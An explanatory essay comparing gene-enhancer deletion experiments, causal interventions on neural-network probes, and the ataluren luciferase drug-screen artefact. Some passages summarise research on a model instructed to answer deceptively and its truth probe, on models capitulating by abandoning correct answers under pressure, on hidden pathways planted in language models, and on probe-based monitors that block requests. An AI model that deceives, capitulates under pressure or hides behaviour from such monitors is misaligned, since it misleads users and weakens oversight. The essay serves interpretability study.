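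They then deleted three pairs of enhancers. The two enhancers in each pair were near the same gene and active in overlapping parts of the limb. Deleting both enhancers near *Gli3* gave embryos a duplicated thumb, and deleting both near *Shox2* shortened the hardened part of the thigh bone. Deleting both near *Sox9* had no visible effect on the limbs.

Osterwalder and colleagues also deleted enhancers in mice that had only one working copy of *Gli3* or *Shox2*. Biologists call this a sensitised background, because the animal already has less of the gene's product and further losses are more likely to have a visible effect. In these mice, deleting even a single enhancer made the limb defect worse.

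A model with invented numbers shows how an enhancer can look unimportant in one mouse and important in another. Suppose each copy of *Gli3* contributes 50 units of expression, with 15 from each of the two enhancers and 20 from other DNA. Suppose the paw develops normally when total expression is at least 60 units, and becomes more abnormal the further the total falls below 60.

| Mouse | Total expression in the model | Forepaw that Osterwalder and colleagues observed |
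|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 100 | Normal |
| One enhancer deleted from both copies | 70 | Normal |
| One gene copy deleted | 50 | Forked thumb |
| Both enhancers deleted from both copies | 40 | Duplicated thumb |
| One gene copy deleted, one enhancer missing from the other | 35 | Extra thumb-like digit |
| One gene copy deleted, both enhancers missing from the other | 20 | Several extra digits |

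In the model, each enhancer always contributes the same amount, and whether its loss matters depends on how close the total is to the threshold. Osterwalder and colleagues similarly interpret enhancers as adding to one another's effects on expression but being able to replace one another in producing a normal limb. The model predicts a 30% drop in expression after a single deletion, but nine of the ten such lines had no significant change. Either the real drops were too small to detect or the remaining enhancers partly compensated for the deleted one.

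The study also searched the genome for redundant enhancers using chromatin marks (chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA), and identified 1,058 genes with five or more enhancers active in the same tissue. Some of these enhancers may be backups, but only deletions could show how many can replace one another.

Fruit flies have similar backups, which biologists call shadow enhancers. Cannavò, Khoueiry and colleagues (2016), in *Shadow Enhancers Are Pervasive Features of Developmental Regulatory Networks*, found likely shadow enhancers at 64% of the loci they examined in the tissue that forms muscle. They also studied natural deletions in 205 inbred lines of flies. Eleven of these lines lacked one of three overlapping enhancers near the gene *rols*. Flies from these lines were viable, although embryos without a working *rols* gene never hatch.

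If two enhancers were completely redundant, mutations could destroy either one without harm, so complete redundancy should not last long in evolution. Cannavò and colleagues found that the activity patterns of neighbouring fly enhancers often overlapped but were identical no more often than expected by chance. They also cite fly enhancers that seem redundant in ordinary conditions but become essential under stress. A deletion experiment done only in ordinary conditions could miss both an enhancer's separate function elsewhere in the body and a need for it that arises only under stress.

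### Testing thousands of reporters at once

Testing enhancers one by one in mouse embryos is slow. In a massively parallel reporter assay, biologists put thousands of sequences into cultured cells together. Each sequence has its own set of barcodes, short DNA tags that the cell copies into RNA when the reporter is active. The activity score is

log₂(RNA count / DNA count),

after adjusting for the total amount of each. A rise of one point means twice as much RNA per copy of DNA.

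Agarwal, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements*, tested more than 680,000 sequences in three types of human cell, and 41.7% were active. Among candidate enhancers, 42.8% were active in a liver cell line, 41.3% in a blood cell line and 25.8% in stem cells. Just over half of the promoters were active in each cell type.

These proportions depend on what counts as active. In *Massively parallel reporter assays and mouse transgenic assays*, Kosicki, Laboy Cintrón and colleagues (2025) tested 50,083 genomic sequences in human neurons and classed 742, or 1.5%, as activators. They required a sequence to score significantly above the range containing 95% of their scrambled controls. Agarwal and colleagues counted a sequence as active if it stood out from shuffled controls at a false discovery rate of 5%. The stricter threshold in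 the 2025 study probably explains much of the gap, though the cells and the choice of sequences also differed.

Kosicki and colleagues then compared the results in cultured neurons with reporter activity in mouse embryos. They built a statistical model to predict embryo results from the parallel assay and chose six sequences whose predicted chance of being active in neural tissue averaged 86%. Five of the six were active, which agrees well with the prediction, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

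They also chose five single-letter changes that had altered activity in the cultured neurons. Four of them also altered activity in embryos, in the expected direction. One of these four reduced activity in the forebrain as predicted but also increased it in the midbrain, which a single type of cultured cell could not have revealed. The fifth had no visible effect, perhaps because that enhancer was already so active that a change was hard to see.

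The agreement is encouraging for predicting where an enhancer can work, but it is not evidence about necessity, because both experiments used reporters. Agarwal and colleagues came closer to testing necessity by comparing their scores with three earlier studies that used CRISPR interference, in which a form of Cas9 that cannot cut DNA carries a repressor to a chosen site and silences the DNA there.

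Silencing candidates with the highest reporter scores was nearly twice as likely to reveal an effect on a gene as silencing those with low scores. However, the scores improved only slightly on an existing prediction from chromatin marks and enhancer-promoter contacts, and only in two of the three studies. Reporter activity is therefore some evidence that a gene depends on an enhancer, though chromatin data may already provide much of that evidence.

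CRISPR interference is also an imperfect standard. Thomas and Buecker point out that silencing can spread to neighbouring regulatory DNA, which would make an element seem necessary even if deleting it would do no harm. Redundancy can also hide an element's real contribution.

### The same DNA tested both ways

A study of the human gene *LDLR*, whose product removes LDL cholesterol from the blood, gives a clear case of agreement between reporter activity and the effects of deleting DNA. In *Functional interrogation of candidate cis-regulatory elements at the LDLR locus*, Leix, Serrano-Zayas and colleagues (2026) used CRISPR to make small cuts at more than 12,000 sites around the gene in liver cells. They fed the cells fluorescent LDL, then isolated the tenth that took up the most and the tenth that took up the least. Cuts at about 9% of the targeted sites in candidate regulatory DNA reduced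 uptake, and the results pointed to 25 separate regions that affect the gene.

One of the strongest regions lay in the first intron of *LDLR*. Deleting it from the genome lowered both *LDLR* RNA and LDL uptake. When Leix and colleagues put part of the region in front of a minimal promoter, it increased a GFP reporter's fluorescence about 50-fold, roughly as much as the SV40 enhancer did. They then tested overlapping fragments in a parallel reporter assay and traced the activity to 129 base pairs.

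This shows that both methods can identify the same enhancer, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose a region that had already shown a strong effect in the CRISPR experiment. Testing all 25 regions with reporters, along with a sample of regions that had no effect, would give a better estimate. The many cuts that had no effect are also weak evidence that the DNA there is unimportant, because repair often changes only a few letters and may leave a nearby protein-binding site intact.

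Raicu, Castanheira and Arnosti (2024), in *Retinoblastoma protein activity revealed by CRISPRi study of divergent Rbf1 and Rbf2*, used disabled Cas9 to bring two fruit fly repressor proteins to the promoters of native genes and to a copy of one promoter that drove a luciferase reporter. The effects on the reporter differed strikingly from those on the native genes, which shows that moving a promoter out of its normal setting can change its response to the same protein. The study tested repression at promoters, so it provides little evidence about how often enhancer assays fail.

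Reporter assays can also miss DNA that a gene needs. Thomas and Buecker describe elements near the mouse gene *Fgf5* that hardly activate a reporter by themselves, although deleting just one can drastically reduce the gene's expression. Each element may act mainly by strengthening the others.

Both kinds of error occur in the DNA that controls alpha-globin, part of the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Two of its five elements are strong enhancers. The other three, R3, Rm and R4, have little or no activity in reporter assays, but expression falls sharply when biologists delete all three. Deleting only one would not reveal this, because the other two can largely compensate. R3 normally contributes less than R4, but it works just as well in R4's position. Its weaker effect must therefore come from its place in the genome, which a reporter assay does not preserve.

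## Probe readings tested by intervening in the network

Biologists delete an enhancer to find out whether a gene needs it. Network researchers can similarly test a decoded signal by changing it inside a working model and watching the output.

### How the interventions work

To erase a decoded direction, a researcher fits a probe, scales its weight vector to length 1 and calls the result ŵ. The researcher then replaces each activation vector h with

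h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and lets the later layers run on h′. Other directions may still carry the property, as the two-channel example showed. A method called iterative nullspace projection therefore fits a new probe to what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. Removing many directions can damage any network, so researchers also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

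Activation patching copies activations from one input into the processing of another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Setting the component's output to zero would be a cruder test, because it would also remove information the two prompts share, such as that both are in English.

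Copying a component's activations from a bad run into a good one tests whether the component is necessary, while copying them from a good run into a bad one tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. Spoiling A in the good run changes nothing, because B still works, but restoring A in the bad run brings the right answer back. If the right answer requires both components, spoiling either one makes the answer wrong, and restoring only one leaves it wrong.

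A researcher can also cut the connection through which one token receives information from another. In an attention module, token t has a query vector q_t, and each token s that it can draw on has a key k_s and a value v_s. The weight that t gives to s is

a_ts = exp(q_t·k_s/√d) / Σ_r exp(q_t·k_r/√d),

where d is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over all the available tokens. Token t then receives the average of the values, weighted by a_ts. Setting one score, q_t·k_s/√d, to minus infinity makes that token's weight zero, and the other weights grow until they again sum to 1. If the lost connection had a weight of 0.98, all the others grow 50-fold.

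### Amnesic probing

Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished and researchers found many kinds of information in activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked how much of this information a model uses. They erased six grammatical properties from BERT's final activations by iterative nullspace projection and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before the erasure was high, about 94%, because the input in this experiment included the word to be predicted.

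| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
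| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT was using something in the erased directions. Erasing the starts and ends of phrases did no harm, even though probes could identify them with much higher accuracy than the roughly 59% from always choosing the more common label.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from erasing it (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with only six properties the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The number of directions removed also varied, from 22 to 738 out of 768. The clearest evidence is the contrast between individual properties, such as phrase boundaries and part of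 speech.

The results also depended on the layer and the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, erasing phrase boundaries from the final layer lowered accuracy slightly, and erasing them from some middle layers lowered it more. BERT may use phrase boundaries early on and no longer need them by the end.

Part of speech mattered most for small grammatical words. With the word hidden, erasing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the erasure, BERT predicted words like "rotate" where "and" belonged.

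### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, intervened on small transformers trained on balanced strings of brackets, such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The researchers could calculate the true value of three variables at every point:

- Depth is the number of open brackets. In the example it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.
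- Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that describes the nesting.
- The top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open, which determines the type of the next closing bracket.

The networks had two layers with one attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) each, and their activation vectors usually had 64 numbers. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. On four harder versions of the task, the networks got more than 99.8% of these pairs right.

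In the second layer, more than 98% of the attention at a closing bracket went to its matching opening bracket. Cutting that connection lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cutting a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The accuracy that remained was almost exactly what guessing would give:

| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Accuracy before the cut | Accuracy after the cut | Accuracy from guessing |
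|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

After the cut, the networks had apparently lost all information about which type of bracket to close. The random cuts are a weak control because a random connection carries almost no attention. They mainly show that masking a connection is harmless in itself.

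Erasing the depth direction, by contrast, caused no loss of accuracy on the harder versions, although probes on those versions explained 71–89% of the variance in depth. Erasing distance directions also did little harm in the basic network. Removing two of them caused no loss, while removing two random directions caused a loss of 0.197. With eight directions removed, the loss was 0.015 for distance directions and 0.485 for random ones.

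Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not necessary. The conclusion is less secure for distance because the distance probe was poor. Its predictions correlated with the true distances at only 0.35, and its R² of −0.17 means it did worse than always predicting the average. Erasing the directions it found may therefore have removed very little information about distance.

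It also matters where the directions were erased. Sharma and colleagues fitted these probes to the output of the last layer and appear to have erased the directions there, after all the attention modules had run. If so, the erasure could show that the final step from activations to a predicted bracket does not need depth, but it could not show whether attention had used depth earlier to find the right bracket. Attention could well use depth this way, because the bracket to close is the most recent one whose opening brought the depth to its current value. After `([{}`, for example, the depth is 2, and the bracket to close is `[`, which brought the depth to 2.

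Another experiment suggests that attention does use the decoded geometry. Sharma and colleagues mapped the probe's directions into the query and key spaces, removed them there, and recalculated the attention weights. Removing eight dimensions lowered the attention on the matching bracket by 0.778, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.890. They do not report the effect of removing random dimensions, which is a serious gap because random directions caused so much damage elsewhere in these networks. Still, the result is evidence against calling depth and distance unused.

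Another control by Sharma and colleagues suggests that erasing a direction is an insensitive test in these networks. A probe read the type of bracket at the top of the stack from the last layer with 100% accuracy, yet erasing the probe's direction did much less harm than cutting the attention connection. The erasure probably left most of the information about the bracket type in place, because the network computes its prediction from the last layer's activations, which must carry the bracket type when the prediction is right. Sharma and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the network uses the top of the stack in the attention pattern and not in the activations.

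Patching helped locate the step at which the bracket type reaches the closing position. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activations at the closing position. Restoring them before the second attention module never corrected the prediction, which shows that the bracket type had not yet reached that position. Restoring them after the module always corrected it, but this was guaranteed because nothing later in the network uses information from other positions.

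One network trained from a different random start reached similar accuracy by using attention in the first layer instead. Sharma and colleagues also trained networks of the same size to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, despite up to three distracting nouns. Cutting the second-layer connection to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks, and the fourth failed only when they cut the connection in both layers. Probes read the subject's number, which the verb depends on, with at least 99% accuracy. This result is therefore a better example of decodable information that a network uses than of the same dissociation in natural language, which is how Sharma and colleagues present it.

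### A truth probe and its features

The experiments on the bracket networks tested whether a whole variable mattered. Tiwari and colleagues started with a direction that does affect behaviour and asked which parts of it produce the effect. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations at layer 20 just before it answered True or False. A probe scored a true statement above a false one in 98% of random pairs.

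They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these directions features. If feature i has direction d_i and activity f_i, then

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, and therefore w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The probe's ranking used |w·d_i|, the alignment between the feature and the probe. The model's ranking used gradients, which measure how much the difference between the logits for True and False responds to a tiny change in f_i. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance alone would give less than one.

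Removing a feature meant subtracting f_i d_i from the activations and letting the model continue. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so it had not simply broken down.

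The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Intervening on shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. Even features that only the probe ranked highly therefore affected answers much more often than random ones.

It may seem circular to choose features partly by the output's sensitivity and then find that removing them changes the output. But sensitivity alone was a poor guide, as a comparison of equal-sized sets shows:

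| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most effective set of features came from the probe itself, once the researchers multiplied each feature's alignment by its activity. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 adds nothing to the score if it is never active, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activity of 20 adds 2. Haufe and colleagues' warning about probe weights also applies here.

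Erasing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does not ignore this readable signal. The study shows that the features most aligned with a causal direction need not account for most of its effect.

In a test on 800 statements, the intervention changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as removing evidence for True. Most of the imbalance is more simply explained by the model's having originally answered True 710 times and False only 90 times. If all answers were equally easy to flip, about 80 of the 90 changes would still have been from True to False. The remaining difference is in the direction they suggest. The changes didn't make the model more honest, as its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

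The autoencoder's reconstruction also missed about 21% of the variation in the activations. Subtracting features doesn't change the missing part, so any information about truth in it survived all of these removals.

Sensitivity and decodability can also diverge during training. Wang and colleagues measured what share of a model's loss gradient fell within the directions that probes found. In Pythia-1B, this share peaked early for parts of speech and then declined, although the probes still worked well. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the decline does not show that the model stopped using parts of speech.

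### Signals that networks do use

In a well-known positive case from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello without ever showing it a board. Probes could still read the state of each square from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations until the probes indicated a different position, the network's predicted moves mostly changed to ones that were legal in the new position. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if the labels distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Pushing activations along these probes' directions also changed the predicted moves.

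Truth directions have also been tested by intervention. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found approximately linear representations of truth and tested them this way. In a 2026 case, erasing the whole direction in a Gemma model that had been instructed to deceive produced a flip rate of 18.1%.

Grammatical number in BERT is a particularly clear case. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the correct verb is "locks" rather than "lock". BERT preferred the correct verb 98.6% of the time. They then used AlterRep, which moves an activation vector across the probe's boundary so that a singular subject registers as plural. At most of the strengths they tested, accuracy fell almost to zero. If the intervention had only damaged the activations,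 BERT should have chosen at random and been right about half the time. Instead, it nearly always chose the verb that matched the implanted number. Because they intervened in the final layer, the result shows that BERT's output step uses number there but is little evidence about earlier layers.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a more recent study, examines capitulation in eight models from two families. A model capitulates when it abandons a correct answer under pressure. The study erases the capitulation direction at every layer, so that no later module can write to it again, and reports that behaviour depends on the direction in models where validation was strong. As a control, it also erases a direction that had failed validation. If that changed behaviour too, the intervention would probably be disturbing the model in some general way.

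### What the interventions disturb

Unlike a probe on a frozen model, these interventions disturb the model. Like a biologist with a tagged cell, the researcher must ask whether the altered system still works as the original did. Comparing it with the untouched model shows how much the output changed, but not whether the intervention removed the intended signal, damaged something else, or produced a state that the model would never reach by itself.

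#### Erasing too little

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, erased probe directions from small networks trained on tasks such as parity, where the network tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. The network must output the parity, so it cannot succeed without computing it. Yet erasing a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and on a related task with permutations. A new probe fitted to the altered activations did as well as the original. In one network, the accuracy was 98.7% before the erasure and 98.8% after.

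Iterative nullspace projection gave the opposite result, removing 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network design. Random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. A researcher who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that these networks did not use the variable.

Jiang also trained networks to report the depth of nested brackets. Erasing 32 directions from a transformer removed 83% of its above-chance accuracy, while erasing random directions removed 4%. This does not contradict the bracket study, because Sharma and colleagues' networks had to predict brackets rather than report depth. But it shows that a near-zero effect from erasing one direction is weak evidence that a network doesn't use depth. Fitting a new probe after the erasure would be an easy way to check whether depth is still readable.

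Jiang argues that a large drop from erasing one direction is equally uninformative about necessity. The drop can still be evidence of use. If erasing a particular direction makes the network fail but erasing random ones does not, the network's output depends on that direction, even if copies of the same information remain elsewhere.

More thorough erasure also has limits. In larger pretrained networks, Jiang's method reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases when erasing at most 256 directions. In one small network, erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance, but the network still solved parity perfectly. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, which linear erasure cannot remove.

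#### Erasing too much

Canby and colleagues measured both incomplete removal and unintended damage with separate probes, trained on data that they had not used to design the interventions. Completeness is 1 when the target property changes exactly as intended. Selectivity is 1 when other properties stay the same. Their overall measure, reliability, is the harmonic mean

R = 2CS/(C + S),

which is low if either completeness C or selectivity S is low. For grammatical number in BERT's last layer, the results at each method's best setting were:

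| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| A gradient-based change (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that, after the erasure, the separate probe still gave about 83% probability to one of the two values, singular or plural, where perfect removal would leave it at 50%. Swapping one value for the other worked much better than removal. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Part of the low score may therefore come from testing probes on activations unlike any in their training data.

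Erasure can also remove properties that merely correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final prediction step. In the experiment with visible words, accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. The erasure had removed 738 of 768 directions and had evidently destroyed much other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares iterative nullspace projection with two more precise methods. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the iterative method did, which would count as no evidence that the model uses the property. This never happened with the other two methods.

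#### Waking a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose the activations are h = (s, 0), where s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and suppose the output depends only on 5·h₂. On ordinary inputs h₂ is always 0, so this part of the network does nothing. Now take a singular input and patch in, from a plural one, only the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The calculation is

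(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1 and the output rises by 5. The network appears to use this direction to determine number, although it does not use s. Patching the whole vector would reveal the mistake, because the vector becomes (1, 0) and the output does not change.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case that Makelov and colleagues found in 2024. Patching one direction in a feed-forward module reduced a model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole module increased it by 8%. The single-direction patch acted through what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour under an intervention.

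To measure how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed silent on every test prompt. The researchers then trained a method to find a direction along which patching would switch the model's answer between "he" and "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the method's successes ran mainly through the planted route. Checking whether the patched activations looked unusual did not reveal these cases, because on this task patches that worked through a planted route tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine patches were.

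In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons operating outside their natural range. That is reassuring, but while the detector caught 80–94% of successes through the more visible planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% where every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural. However, when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. They could not confirm that those successes came from the wrong mechanism.

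#### Self-repair

Even a clean removal can understate a component's contribution, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over when researchers disable the main ones. In a related effect, later layers of BERT partly recovered part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had erased from an early layer. The healthy mice with one limb enhancer missing are a close parallel. However, a backup enhancer may already be active before the deletion, while some backup heads become active only when the main heads are disabled.

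The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it offset about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally raises the right answer's logit by 2 would lower the logit by only 0.6, and a researcher who treated that drop as the head's full contribution would underestimate it by 70%. Sharma and colleagues' bracket networks had only one head per layer, so no other head in the same layer could take over. Cutting a single connection in a larger model may have a much smaller effect.

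Restoring components in a spoiled run can reveal backups, since either member of a redundant pair may be enough to bring the answer back. Researchers can also disable components in pairs, as biologists did with the limb enhancers, but the number of experiments grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads and therefore 10,296 pairs.

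## Drug screens and model monitors that relied on a readout

Deleting an enhancer or erasing a direction from a network takes work, and people often act on a readout without doing either. Drug researchers choose compounds by how brightly treated cells glow, and AI companies block requests that score highly on a probe. These decisions go wrong when the readout responds to something other than its target, but some of them don't require the system to use the signal.

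### A drug chosen for its glow

A ribosome builds a protein by reading messenger RNA three letters at a time until it reaches a stop signal. A nonsense mutation creates a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so the cell makes a shortened protein or none. These mutations cause about a tenth of human genetic disease, including some cases of cystic fibrosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. A drug that made ribosomes read through the premature stop might treat many of these diseases.

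Karijolich and Yu (2014), in *Therapeutic suppression of premature termination codons*, describe the search that led to the drug candidate ataluren, first known as PTC124. Researchers screened about 800,000 compounds on human cells that carried a firefly luciferase gene with a premature stop codon. A cell could make working luciferase only when a ribosome read through the stop codon, so they took more light as a sign of more read-through.

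But the light also depends on how long each luciferase molecule lasts. Let P be the rate at which ribosomes reach the premature stop, r the fraction that read through it, and d the rate at which luciferase breaks down. The amount of luciferase settles at

L = rP/d.

Even without a drug, r is slightly above zero, because stop signals leak. Doubling r doubles the light, and so does halving d.

*Molecular basis for the high-affinity binding and stabilization of firefly luciferase* reports that luciferase turns the drug ataluren and ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy, into a product that inhibits the enzyme. This product also protects luciferase from breakdown, so the enzyme builds up in the cell. At the end of the experiment, the researchers add a large dose of luciferase's fuel, which displaces the inhibitor, and the extra enzyme can make the cells brighter even though the drug blocks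 luciferase.

*Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression* (2009) warns that such direct effects on a reporter are highly reproducible, so repeating the screen would not have exposed the problem. Screening more compounds doesn't help either. If one compound in 100,000 causes read-through and one in 10,000 stabilises luciferase, a screen of 800,000 would turn up 8 that cause read-through and 80 that stabilise luciferase.

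The error arose because the treatment acted on the reporter. Sorting stem cells by an inaccurate *Nanog* reporter puts some of them in the wrong group, but a screen also selects for anything that makes the reporter brighter, including compounds that stop the reporter from tracking its target.

### Testing the drug on other reporters

One way to separate the two effects is to give the drug to cells whose luciferase gene has no premature stop. In these cells, the drug can increase the light by stabilising luciferase but not by causing read-through. McElroy, Nomura and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)*, using the antibiotic G418, which is known to cause read-through, as a positive control. The table gives the brightest result for each drug relative to untreated cells.

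| Luciferase gene | G418 | Ataluren |
|---|---|---|
| With a premature stop | 148 times | 1.74 times |
| Without one | No increase | 1.85 times |

If ataluren stabilises luciferase equally in both kinds of cell, its effect on read-through is 1.74/1.85, or about 0.94, where 1 means no effect. Given the scatter among the five repeats, the true value could be as high as about 1.25. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on read-through in these cells but not a small one.

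McElroy and colleagues then tested proteins unrelated to firefly luciferase. They put premature stops into three proteins: the enzyme that *lacZ* encodes, a luciferase from the sea pansy *Renilla*, and collagen VII. For collagen VII, they used two mutations that cause a severe blistering disease. They also made 12 versions of a keratin protein with a yellow fluorescent tag, one for each combination of the three stop signals and the four possible next letters. G418 increased the amount of full-length protein in every case, while ataluren had no measurable effect in any.

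G418 worked in these assays, so they could detect read-through, but the *lacZ* assay needed more G418 than the firefly assay and so might miss a weak drug. Roberts (2013), in *A Read-Through Drug Put through Its Paces*, concluded that if ataluren did help some patients, luck was a more likely explanation than read-through.

Ataluren's defenders point to evidence that does not involve firefly luciferase. Michorowska (2021), in *Ataluren*, reviews experiments on mice with a nonsense mutation in the gene for dystrophin, the muscle protein that people with Duchenne lack. Treated muscles contained 20–25% of the normal amount of dystrophin in one study and about 5% in an independent study. Stabilising luciferase could not explain either result. Michorowska also describes experiments with purified ribosomes in which ataluren interfered with the proteins that end translation. The effect required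 10 to 30 times the concentration that researchers usually add to cell cultures, though cells may accumulate the drug.

*Ataluren suppresses a premature termination codon in an MPS I-H mouse* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) tested the drug with NanoLuc, a luciferase engineered from a shrimp protein and unrelated to the firefly enzyme. Ataluren did not affect NanoLuc without a premature stop, a control that the firefly reporter failed. When NanoLuc had a premature stop, ataluren increased the signal five- to sevenfold in human kidney cells and two- to threefold in rat thyroid cells. One author worked for PTC Therapeutics, which developed ataluren.

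Wang and colleagues also tested mouse cells with a nonsense mutation in the gene for α-L-iduronidase, an enzyme that breaks down certain sugars. Ataluren increased the enzyme's activity tenfold, but only to 0.045% of normal. The stored sugars nevertheless fell by up to 63%. The enzyme measurement is more direct evidence of read-through, because a drug might reduce the stored sugars in some other way.

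Another NanoLuc experiment had the opposite result. In *Aminoglycosides, but not PTC124 (Ataluren), rescue nonsense mutations in the leptin receptor*, Bolze, Mocek and colleagues (2017) found that G418 restored a secreted form of NanoLuc in the same human kidney cell line, while ataluren did not. The two experiments differed in where the stop codons were placed and how the genes were introduced. Exchanging constructs between the laboratories would help show which difference matters.

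The firefly screen is thus poor evidence that ataluren causes read-through, but later experiments make some read-through plausible. *Pharmaceuticals Promoting Premature Termination Codon Readthrough* counts more than 50 publications that report read-through with ataluren in nearly 40 non-clinical disease models. However, a count of positive reports gives little information about how often the drug fails.

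### What happened in patients

In the first large trial of ataluren for cystic fibrosis, 238 patients took the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. *Targeted therapies to improve CFTR function in cystic fibrosis* reports that a standard measure of lung function fell by 2.5 percentage points with the drug and 5.5 with the placebo, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.12). The drug seemed to help patients who did not regularly inhale the antibiotic tobramycin (p = 0.0082), but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

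They suspected that tobramycin interfered with ataluren. Part of their evidence came from another luciferase assay, the kind of readout already in dispute. *Efficacy and safety of ataluren in patients with nonsense-mutation cystic fibrosis* (2020) describes a second trial, designed to test this idea in patients not taking antibiotics of tobramycin's class. Cystic Fibrosis News Today's *Ataluren Fails to Pass Muster as Treatment for Severe Form of Cystic Fibrosis* reports that this 279-patient trial also failed and that the company stopped developing the drug for cystic fibrosis.

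The results for Duchenne were less clear. In a trial of 228 boys described in *Gene-based therapies for neuromuscular disorders*, ataluren did not significantly improve how far they could walk in six minutes, but it did in a subgroup that the researchers had specified beforehand.

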